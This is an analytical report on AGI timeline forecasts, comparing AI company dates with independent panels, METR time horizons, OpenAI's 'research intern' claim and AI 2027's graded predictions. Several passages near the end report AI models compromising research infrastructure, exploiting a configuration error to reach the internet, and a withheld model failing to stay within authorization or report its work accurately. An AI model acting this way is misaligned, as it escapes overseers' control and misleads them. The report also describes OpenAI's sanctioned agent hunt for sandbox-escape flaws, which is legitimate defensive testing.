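Time horizons measure software work, and the last step of the calculation, from long software tasks to AGI, has the least data behind it. Even within software, METR has too few long tasks. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A work-year is 125 times that long, so the dates in the first table depend on the trend continuing for seven doublings past what METR can currently measure well.

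Success half the time is also far below what most employers would accept from unsupervised work. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Extending Opus 4.6's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds. That figure is too rough to use as an estimate, but it shows how far a 12-hour horizon at 50% success can be from reliable work. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% horizon, but from a much lower starting point.

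The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come with complete instructions, and a computer can score the results. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic tests. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, however, Redwood Research puts the 50% horizon at around 20 times METR's figure. The same model can therefore have a horizon of an afternoon, a day or several weeks, depending on the kind of programming.

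METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined tasks outside software, including self-driving and using a computer through its graphical interface. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Suppose AI's horizon in some kind of office work is a thousandth of its horizon in software, and both double every four months. The office-work horizon would then reach any given length three years and four months later than the software horizon, so it would reach a work-year in late 2031 instead of July 2028. The later date is the relevant one under LEAP's definition of AGI.

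*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, from the newsletter Second Thoughts, argued in 2025 that METR's study showed little about AGI and was, if anything, evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The case against those forecasts looks weaker now that the horizon has doubled faster than every seven months, the rate in the original study. The point about AGI still holds, because a faster trend in software doesn't show how long a horizon AGI needs.

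That target could turn out to be shorter or longer than a work-year. METR counts only tasks that can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour problems are still one-hour tasks. Much of a person's working year consists of jobs that take hours or days, and an agent with a one-week horizon might do most of them. But people also rely on background knowledge, such as why a project took its present form and which colleague to ask when something goes wrong. METR's tasks leave out most of this knowledge, so an agent could have a one-year horizon on them and still be unable to do a job that a person learned in a month.

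## What dates do AI companies give, and how do they compare with independent forecasts?

Most AI company leaders who name a date expect AGI, or something close to it, before 2030. The median expert on the LEAP panel expects it about twenty years later, but the AI Futures Project's trend-based forecasts are close to the companies' dates.

The table lists the main public statements in order. A target is what a company is trying to build by a certain date, a forecast is what someone expects to happen, and an extrapolation is what would follow if a trend continued.

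| Who | When | Milestone | Date given | Probability | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single person | End of 2025 | None | Forecast |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Late 2024 | AI more intelligent than all people combined | 2030 | "100%" | Forecast |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 | None | Forecast |
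| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Early 2025 | AGI | Before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 | "Probably" | Forecast |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "Powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None | Forecast |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2025 | Superintelligence | "In sight" | None | Forecast with no date |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI research intern | September 2026 | None | Target |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | None | Target |
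| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | AI successor built with no human involvement | 2027; end of 2028 | About 30%; roughly 60% | Forecast |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | None | Extrapolation |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | October 2026 | AGI | "Two to three years" | None | Forecast |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | November 2026 | AGI | 2028 | 65% | Forecast |

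Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* gathered the statements by Musk, Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg in late 2025, and The Decoder reported Clark's probabilities. Apart from Musk, who claimed certainty about 2030, only Clark and Legg gave probabilities. Musk's first deadline passed at the end of 2025, and in spring 2026 the median LEAP expert still put AGI in 2050.

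Altman presented OpenAI's two targets in a livestream in October 2025. Asked when AGI would arrive, he said the term had become "hugely overloaded" and gave the March 2028 target instead, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reports that he also warned OpenAI "may totally fail" to meet it. But a journalist at The Information treated the same two dates as a "very specific prediction" by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. March 2028 is hard to use as a forecast because a company can set itself a target it has a 30% or a 90% chance of meeting, and Altman gave no probability.

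Anthropic (2025) gave its date for powerful AI in a submission to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March 2025. It defines powerful AI as a system that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use every interface available to a person doing digital work. The fuller description in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* adds that the system can work alone on tasks lasting hours, days or weeks, and that its developer could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

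Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) makes a more modest forecast. If the recent trend holds, AI could take on tasks in 2026 that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. Anthropic describes these as tasks AI can "reliably" complete, but its latest example, 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, is METR's estimate of the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. At an 80% success rate, the estimate falls to 1 hour 10 minutes.

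If "weeks" means two working weeks, or 80 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months, the 50% horizon would reach that length in January 2027 and the 80% horizon around the end of that year. Anthropic's 2027 date would therefore hold at either success rate, though only just at 80%.

The same Anthropic post discusses AI that designs and trains its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Clark as writing that this could become possible "in the near future". The post itself says such self-improvement is not inevitable, so Clark's own probabilities are the more useful forecast.

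### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that, "according to our measurements", the company had reached its first target, a "research intern". OpenAI uses this term for a system that completes clearly specified research work under human direction, including some work that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

This definition is fairly easy to meet. It sets no success rate, so a system that completes one such task in five might qualify. It also allows people to intervene. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Those are the longest tasks for which OpenAI states an intervention rate, although its definition includes work lasting a few days.

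OpenAI also did the measuring, using an AI classifier to judge whether its researchers' sessions with coding agents had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Open-ended research is probably harder to judge than a bug fix, so the remaining sessions may overstate how good the agents are at research.

A follow-up on 18 November, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports how often agents finished without help. Their estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents working alone failed at about two in three of the longer tasks a month after OpenAI announced its intern. This doesn't contradict the claim, since human interns need help too, but "automated" implies little independence here.

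Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The Russian press account *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) lists the rates:

| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
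| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

The figure for launching training runs comes from OpenAI. OpenAI also cautions that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they give to agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026).

Another widely reported figure is even weaker evidence of independence. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

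In a staff survey, OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. To qualify as the Automated Coder, the agents would have to be worth giving up all the company's human software engineers. The comparison is rough, because three months is a short time and research teams include people who aren't engineers. Still, the survey suggests that by autumn 2026 agents had become very valuable to OpenAI but had not reached the Automated Coder level.

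The March 2028 target depends more on research judgement. OpenAI's staff said people were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. They credited people with nearly all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's two newest flagship models. But according to Infobae, researchers working on the first stage of GPT-6.2's training had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Another researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

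### Matching the milestones

To find out how much earlier the companies' dates are, we need to compare each one with the independent forecast for the most similar milestone.

| Company milestone and date | Nearest independent milestone | Independent date | How much earlier the company is |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: automated AI researcher, March 2028 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | A few months to two years |
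| OpenAI: automated AI researcher, March 2028 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | Not earlier |
| Anthropic's trend: eight-hour tasks at 80% success, October 2026 | The same | 2028 (LEAP superforecasters), 2030 (LEAP experts) | One to four years |
| Altman, Hassabis and Legg: AGI, 2028 or 2029 | First general AI system | October 2032 (Metaculus) | Three to five years |
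| Amodei: better than almost all humans at almost all things, 2026 or 2027 | HLMI | 2042 (ESPAI) | About 15 years |
| Anthropic: powerful AI, early 2027 | LEAP's AGI | 2050, if before 2100 | About 23 years |

The October 2026 date comes from applying Anthropic's four-month doubling time to the 3 hours 6 minutes that Claude Mythos Preview reached in May. Anthropic has not given that date.

The companies' dates for automated AI research are not unusually early. OpenAI's automated researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which only has to program. It is probably easier than the AI Futures Project's superhuman researcher, because it would work under human supervision and OpenAI doesn't say it will outperform the best people. Yet if nobody deliberately slows progress, Lifland and colleagues expect the superhuman researcher sooner than OpenAI expects its supervised one. Clark's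 30% chance by 2027 also looks cautious beside their forecast, but he gave it six months earlier, before METR had studied Anthropic's research.

Company and independent forecasts differ most when the milestone covers most or all human work. Legg gives AGI a 65% chance by 2028, while the LEAP experts' answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

Amodei's wording might explain much of the gap between his date and ESPAI's. He said "almost all" humans and "almost all" things, while HLMI has to do every task, including physical ones. In the 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the median date for AI that can do 99% of human tasks was 25 years later than the date for 90%, a bigger difference than the gap between Amodei and ESPAI. But LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and lets a system fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and its panel's date is still later than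 ESPAI's. So a lower requirement doesn't reliably produce an earlier date when different people answer.

A different LEAP question comes closest to Amodei's picture. In the panel's rapid scenario for 2030, AI outperforms any human software engineer, writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. Gizmodo reported that experts gave this a 23% chance, but the figure is the share of the panel they expected to choose the scenario. Even so, their answer shows that many of them took the possibility seriously, which is easy to miss from the 2050 date alone.

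### Why the companies expect AGI sooner

Easier milestones explain only some of the gap. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and cover every desk job, which Anthropic's powerful AI doesn't. But Anthropic's has to match Nobel Prize winners, while LEAP's only has to do better work than nine in ten professionals. Nobody has asked the LEAP panel about Anthropic's definition, so we can't calculate how many years these differences account for. The AI Futures Project provides a partial test because its forecasters also use a demanding milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work. In November they gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. People who expect fast enough progress can therefore reach the companies' dates without an easy definition.

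Private knowledge of unreleased models is a more promising explanation, because companies test systems for weeks or months before outsiders see them. After METR published its findings from eleven weeks at Anthropic, Lifland moved his date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027. Before publication, Anthropic's staff had good reason to expect faster progress than outsiders did.

But three years is a small part of a gap of more than twenty, and some private information is quite similar to public information. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. At OpenAI's rate, progress that would take ten years on Epoch's trend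 would take about eight and a half.

Some inside information even makes the models look less capable. Working alone, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI staff gave them, yet METR had already measured time horizons of at least 16 hours at 50% success. Sarma and colleagues add that people with similar training in the same organisation often reach very different conclusions from the same data. This disagreement suggests that access to unreleased models does not settle the question.

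Outsiders most readily suggest commercial incentives as the explanation. Investors will pay more for a company they think is two years from AGI than for one they think is twenty years away. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, called the excitement about AGI "hypnosis". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days away from its stock market debut.

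Many people without a stake in the AI companies, including most of LEAP's experts, give later dates than the companies do, as would be expected if money were the main reason for the early ones. But some of the earliest forecasts come from outside the companies. Kokotajlo has kept publishing early dates since leaving OpenAI. Bengio and Hinton, two of AI's best-known critics, put their names to a paper that said AI might automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

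Companies also say things that could cost them money. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki publicly hoped the industry would slow down and asked for mandatory safety rules. This is weaker evidence of sincerity than it seems, because a company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. Company leaders may well believe their dates and still choose to publicise the ones that help them.

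Incentives are a greater problem when a company assesses its own progress. OpenAI chose the intern target, defined it, measured its progress and announced success in the month it had promised. If it had missed the target, it would have had to explain the failure to investors and the press. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions should be independent of the organisations they make predictions about, and the same reasoning applies to judging whether a company has met its target.

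Who chooses to work at AI companies probably explains more of the difference between company and independent forecasts than incentives do. People who expect AGI within five years have an unusually strong reason to join an AI company, while people who think the idea is nonsense have a reason to work elsewhere. Anthropic's own survey is consistent with this: its staff were far more likely than American adults to expect AI capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But the staff also know more about AI than the public does, so the survey can't separate the effect of selection from that of knowledge.

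Kokotajlo's case doesn't separate these explanations either. He still gave early dates after leaving OpenAI, so his belief in them doesn't depend on a salary from the company, but he may have joined because he already expected rapid progress. Asking people for their dates before they join, and again a year later, would be more informative. Selection would be the better explanation if the dates barely moved, but if they moved much earlier, people were probably learning something inside or picking up their colleagues' opinions.

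Not every insider is optimistic. Sarma and colleagues describe disagreements inside organisations, which suggests that working at an AI company doesn't produce a single view. Gizmodo names Benioff and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, who called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", but these examples are weaker evidence. Benioff's company, Salesforce, doesn't compete to build the most advanced models, and Suleyman may have been judging whether anyone should pursue superintelligence rather than when it could arrive.

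Selection also doesn't determine who is right. Geologists who expect to find oil are more likely to join a drilling company, but they may still be correct. LEAP has its own selection effect, since few of its panellists work at the leading companies. The rest of the gap seems to come mostly from disagreement about whether rapid progress in software and research will carry over to every other kind of desk work, and unreleased coding models provide little evidence on that.

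### "Could build by" and "will release by"

Company dates usually refer to when the company could build a system, but customers and governments often read them as release dates. For example, people expected OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026), but the company dropped the release in late September. It told Bloomberg that the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

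GPT-6.1 Astra existed by September, but OpenAI never released it, and customers didn't get a new Astra model until GPT-6.2 came out on 17 November. GPT-6.1 Astra should therefore count when judging forecasts about what AI can do, but not forecasts about products. The delay lasted only weeks, but a company could hold back a much more capable system for longer. If the first AGI stayed inside the company that built it, Anthropic's prediction could come true while LEAP's milestone, which requires a system on sale, remained unmet.

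The gap between building a model and releasing it also affects what outsiders know. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra is its "first externally released model" to meet the High threshold for AI self-improvement in the company's safety rules. This wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

In 2026, OpenAI paused development as well as releases. On 20 July, after finding that its agents had compromised research infrastructure, it shut down the service it used for training and restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on GPT-6 Astra because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities.

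The August restrictions mostly shifted computing power to other models rather than reducing its use. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, that increase offset about 85% of the fall. These numbers imply that Astra-class work had been roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%. A restriction on one model can therefore delay that model much more than it delays the company's research overall. These figures cover only one week, though, and restrictions on every advanced model would leave fewer places to move the work.

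In September, OpenAI imposed a broader pause, stopping training of its most capable models after one exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training and internal use resumed on 1 October, so the pause began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which is probably a mistake. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, and the company fixed these flaws before resuming training.

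The two pauses lasted 25 days in total, less than 3% of the 29 months between OpenAI's announcement of its targets and March 2028. Even if all research had stopped on those days, the pauses would have delayed the target by less than a month. OpenAI kept the March 2028 date in its September report, after the first pause. The restrictions that followed could matter more, because the most advanced models now train without internet access and every new safeguard takes time to build and test.

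OpenAI says that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow or stop development if it can't make a system safe enough. If that leads to a long pause, OpenAI could know how to build an automated researcher by March 2028 but choose not to finish it, or finish it and allow only limited use. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI has a 60% chance of being able to build the system by then and a 70% chance of going ahead if it can. The chance that the system is at work by March 2028 is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. A forecaster who expects technical progress to continue could still move the expected date of use later after a serious incident.

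## Have recent forecasts about agents and benchmarks come true?

Many of the people and companies that forecast when AGI will arrive also made predictions about 2025 and 2026. We can now compare most of those predictions with what happened, though it is too early to check a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

### Agents at work

In January 2025, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies" (VentureBeat, 2025). According to Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, OpenAI's chief product officer, Kevin Weil, soon said agents would do tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms.

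Altman's prediction is hard to fault because he said "may" and because one useful agent at one firm would satisfy the first half of it. Weil's examples are easier to check. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, but agents of this kind struggled to attract many users, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Coding agents did much better. By September 2025, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

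The second half of the prediction, about company output, is easiest to test in software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* follows more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and estimates what each generation of AI tools added. Autocomplete raised the number of code changes by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%, so agents increased the amount of code programmers write far more than the amount of software that reaches users.

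Checking the extra code takes up some of the gain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. The payments company Stripe is one of a few companies that have gone further than most. It is fair to say that agents have joined the workforce there, since they produce more than 1,300 accepted code changes a week that contain no human-written code.

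People often quote two forecasts by the research firm Gartner alongside Altman's. In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Two months later, it predicted that 40% of business applications would include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. Even if the second forecast comes true, we will learn little from it about how much work agents do, because a software maker can add an agent that nobody uses. The first forecast has a year left. Adoption could grow despite many cancellations if companies try more projects than they keep.

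In October 2025, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said people should expect a decade of agents rather than a year of them. It's too early to judge a ten-year forecast, but in July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg said agents had advanced more slowly than he expected, which fits Karpathy's view better than Altman's.

### Ninety percent of the code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and "may" be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. He did not specify whose code he meant, and he expected programmers to keep deciding what an application should do, how to design it and whether it was secure (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, transcript, 2025).

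Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (October 2025) checked Amodei's prediction seven months after he made it, using the most generous reading, that he meant code at Anthropic. AI wrote about 90% of the merged code (code accepted into a shared codebase) on some teams, but only around half across the company. Counting scripts that people ran once and threw away would bring the company-wide share closer to 90%, but few people include those when they talk about how much code a programmer writes.

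That same autumn, Amodei said the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it applied to many teams, "not uniformly". In his early 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, he said it had come true "at least at some places". Individual engineers had passed 90% by then. Nolan (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months.

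Estimates for larger groups depend heavily on whose code is counted, and how:

- *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) cites a study of 170,000 developers that estimated AI's share of the Python functions written by contributors in the United States.
- DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) draws on more than 400 companies. DX, which sells tools for measuring programmers' productivity, asks developers how much of their merged code came from AI without major rewriting. They may give too high a number if they think their employer wants them to use AI.
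- Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, counted only code changes in public AI projects that carried traces of an agent. Their method misses autocomplete and code pasted from a chatbot, so the true share is higher.

| Code counted | When | AI's share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US contributors | End of 2024 | 29–30% | *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* |
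| Some Microsoft projects | April 2025 | 20–30% | *Vibe Coding* |
| Merged code at Anthropic | October 2025 | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code at surveyed companies | Early 2026 | 27.4% | DX |
| Merged code at surveyed companies | April–June 2026 | More than half | DX |
| New code at Google | 2026 | 75% | *Vibe Coding* |
| Merged code at Anthropic | May 2026 | Over 80% | Anthropic |
| Merged lines in public AI projects | April–June 2026 | 20.6% | Bodkin and colleagues |

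None of these groups had reached 90% by September 2025, when Amodei's six months ended. Anthropic's "over 80%" came 14 months after the prediction, about three times the midpoint of his range. The prediction was further off for programmers in general. But Amodei was right about the direction, and the change was fast. In the public AI projects, the traceable share of merged lines grew more than sevenfold in six months, from 2.7% in the last quarter of 2025.

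The prediction would matter less to AGI dates even if it had come true on time. Patel objected that compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, already write nearly all the instructions a computer runs, and nobody calls that automating the programmer. Amodei agreed that the share of lines is a "very weak criterion" and described a series of harder ones:

1. AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
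2. AI writes all of them.
3. AI does 90% of a software engineer's present tasks from start to finish, including testing and setting up computers.
4. AI does all of those tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that reaching the first step would less than double engineers' productivity, partly because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code. The AI Futures Project forecasts the Automated Coder, which is closer to the fourth step.

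### Scores on tests

Forecasters did better at predicting test scores. In a survey that the website AI Digest opened at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the outcomes. The last column of the table shows the actual change as a percentage of the forecast change, so 100% is a perfect forecast and a higher number means that forecasters underestimated the change.

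| Measure | Start | Forecast | Outcome | Actual change as share of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
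| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 227% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

(Some starting scores come from OpenAI's o3 model. AI Digest added these only several weeks after the survey opened, so early respondents saw lower ones.)

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, two others were too low, and only the SWE-bench forecast was too high. On Cybench, where the forecast was too low, some respondents who explained their answers had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores that might attract scrutiny. The SWE-bench error is harder to explain. Companies were working hard to improve their scores, and respondents expected progress to continue until models had solved nearly every problem. But Epoch AI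 reported that the models it had tested had together solved 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to beat their combined total to reach the forecast of 88%.

These respondents were not typical, since AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Groups that forecast later dates for AGI have usually underestimated how well AI would do on tests. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

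The LEAP panel made the same kind of error more recently. Its experts' median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 33% on one of the test's problem sets. The sets differ in difficulty, but an easy set probably doesn't explain a score more than twice the forecast.

The panel's forecast of a 3.4-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 also looks too low. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the Mythos preview's result of 3 hours 6 minutes came on 8 May, 18 days after the survey opened. Measured in doublings, the horizon had already grown by almost nine-tenths of what the experts expected by December. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours at the end of 2026, though METR may publish a lower number because it has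 too few long tasks.

The AI researchers in ESPAI's 2023 round also look too cautious on at least one milestone. They gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could fine-tune an open-source language model unaided. One task in the RE-Bench benchmark is to fine-tune GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts, and the best model averaged 1.13 by the end of 2025. That average covered only five of the seven tasks, but the survey question was only about what a leading laboratory could achieve, so this milestone has very probably been met.

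Finding and patching a security flaw is probably feasible too, although Cybench tests whether a model can exploit flaws, not repair them. Replicating a machine-learning paper is harder to judge. A laboratory might manage it with one well-chosen paper, but OpenAI's agents, working alone, could launch training runs for colleagues only 35% of the time.

### Marking *AI 2027*

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story with numerical predictions. In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025 by comparing how fast each quantity had changed with the predicted pace. A score of 1 means the quantity changed at the predicted pace, and 0.5 means it changed half as fast. The group averaged these scores within categories, such as computing power or revenue, and then across categories. This put overall progress at between 58% and 66% of the predicted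 pace, which the group summarised as roughly 65%.

Counting all 15 predictions separately would have given a higher score, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of them concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The forecasters rejected this method because they are more uncertain about what a given amount of computing power will achieve than about how much there will be. That reason is sensible, and choosing the lower score makes them more credible.

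The forecasters turn the score into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline. In *AI 2027*, the rapid advance from automated coding to superintelligence lasts all of 2027, starting about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32 and the 12 months of 2027 become about 18, so the advance starts in December 2027 and ends in mid-2029. It would start in May 2027 at 84% and in April 2028 at 58%, so the choice of how to average the 15 numbers moves the start by 11 months. After the forecasters allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, their model put the whole period between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

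The grades given to several individual predictions also depend on judgement. *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The AI Futures Project counted Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5% as the best actual result, which made the gain only about a fifth of what was predicted. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, credited the same model with 80% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 82% in September, and called the prediction remarkably close. The higher scores probably come from letting a model try each problem several times and submit its best answer.

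METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace expected from a typical run of the project's 2025 model in which superhuman coding arrives in March 2027. It grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's original graph, but that graph contained an error.

The effect of AI on the speed of AI research was the hardest prediction to grade, because nobody measures it directly. The estimated speedup was well behind the forecast, mainly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

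In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the overall mark to between 70% and 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his summary. They had also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including mid-2025 benchmark scores that real AI systems had missed, so the higher mark isn't good evidence that progress had caught up with the story. They said the story's mid-2026 section also went wrong, since they had seen no sign of the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and buying computing power as a top priority.

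The forecasters chose the predictions, estimated the unobservable quantities and graded the results themselves, so they had reasons to be lenient. The outside assessment is some reassurance because it rated their SWE-bench forecast more favourably than they did. Lifland explained on AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median only when the writing began. By publication, that median had moved to 2028. Progress at 65–75% of the story's pace is therefore roughly what Kokotajlo expected in April 2025, and doesn't show that his forecast was wrong by a third.

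### Late on tests, early on use?

These results suggest that AI passes tests sooner than forecast but people put it to work later. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, similarly says that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect AGI early, but more useful at the rate predicted by those who expect it late.

Most of the test forecasts that proved too cautious came from panels and tournaments, while the predictions about agents at work that proved too early came from the heads of companies that sell agents. The contrast may therefore have more to do with who was forecasting than with what they forecast. People excited about AI have expected too much from tests as well. *2025 in AI predictions* lists one forecaster who gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics,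 in 2025. No OpenAI model solved one that year.

It is fairer to check people who forecast both test scores and revenue. The AI Digest respondents were close on most tests but expected less than half of the revenue growth that followed, which is the opposite of the pattern. Some of their error came from an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the three companies' combined revenue rate had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But even tripling the correct figure, at the optimistic end of what respondents assumed, gives only $19.2 billion, and the rate grew almost fivefold. The same people greatly overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

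*AI 2027* is another exception to the pattern. It overestimated SWE-bench scores and slightly underestimated revenue, but correctly predicted that coding agents would take off while personal-assistant agents struggled to find users.

So "use" is too broad a category. Spending on AI has grown faster than almost anyone expected, and writing code with AI has spread quickly, though later than Amodei predicted. Output of finished software and public concern about technology have grown much less than the optimists expected. A company's payment for an AI service can count as revenue for Anthropic long before the company earns anything from using the service.

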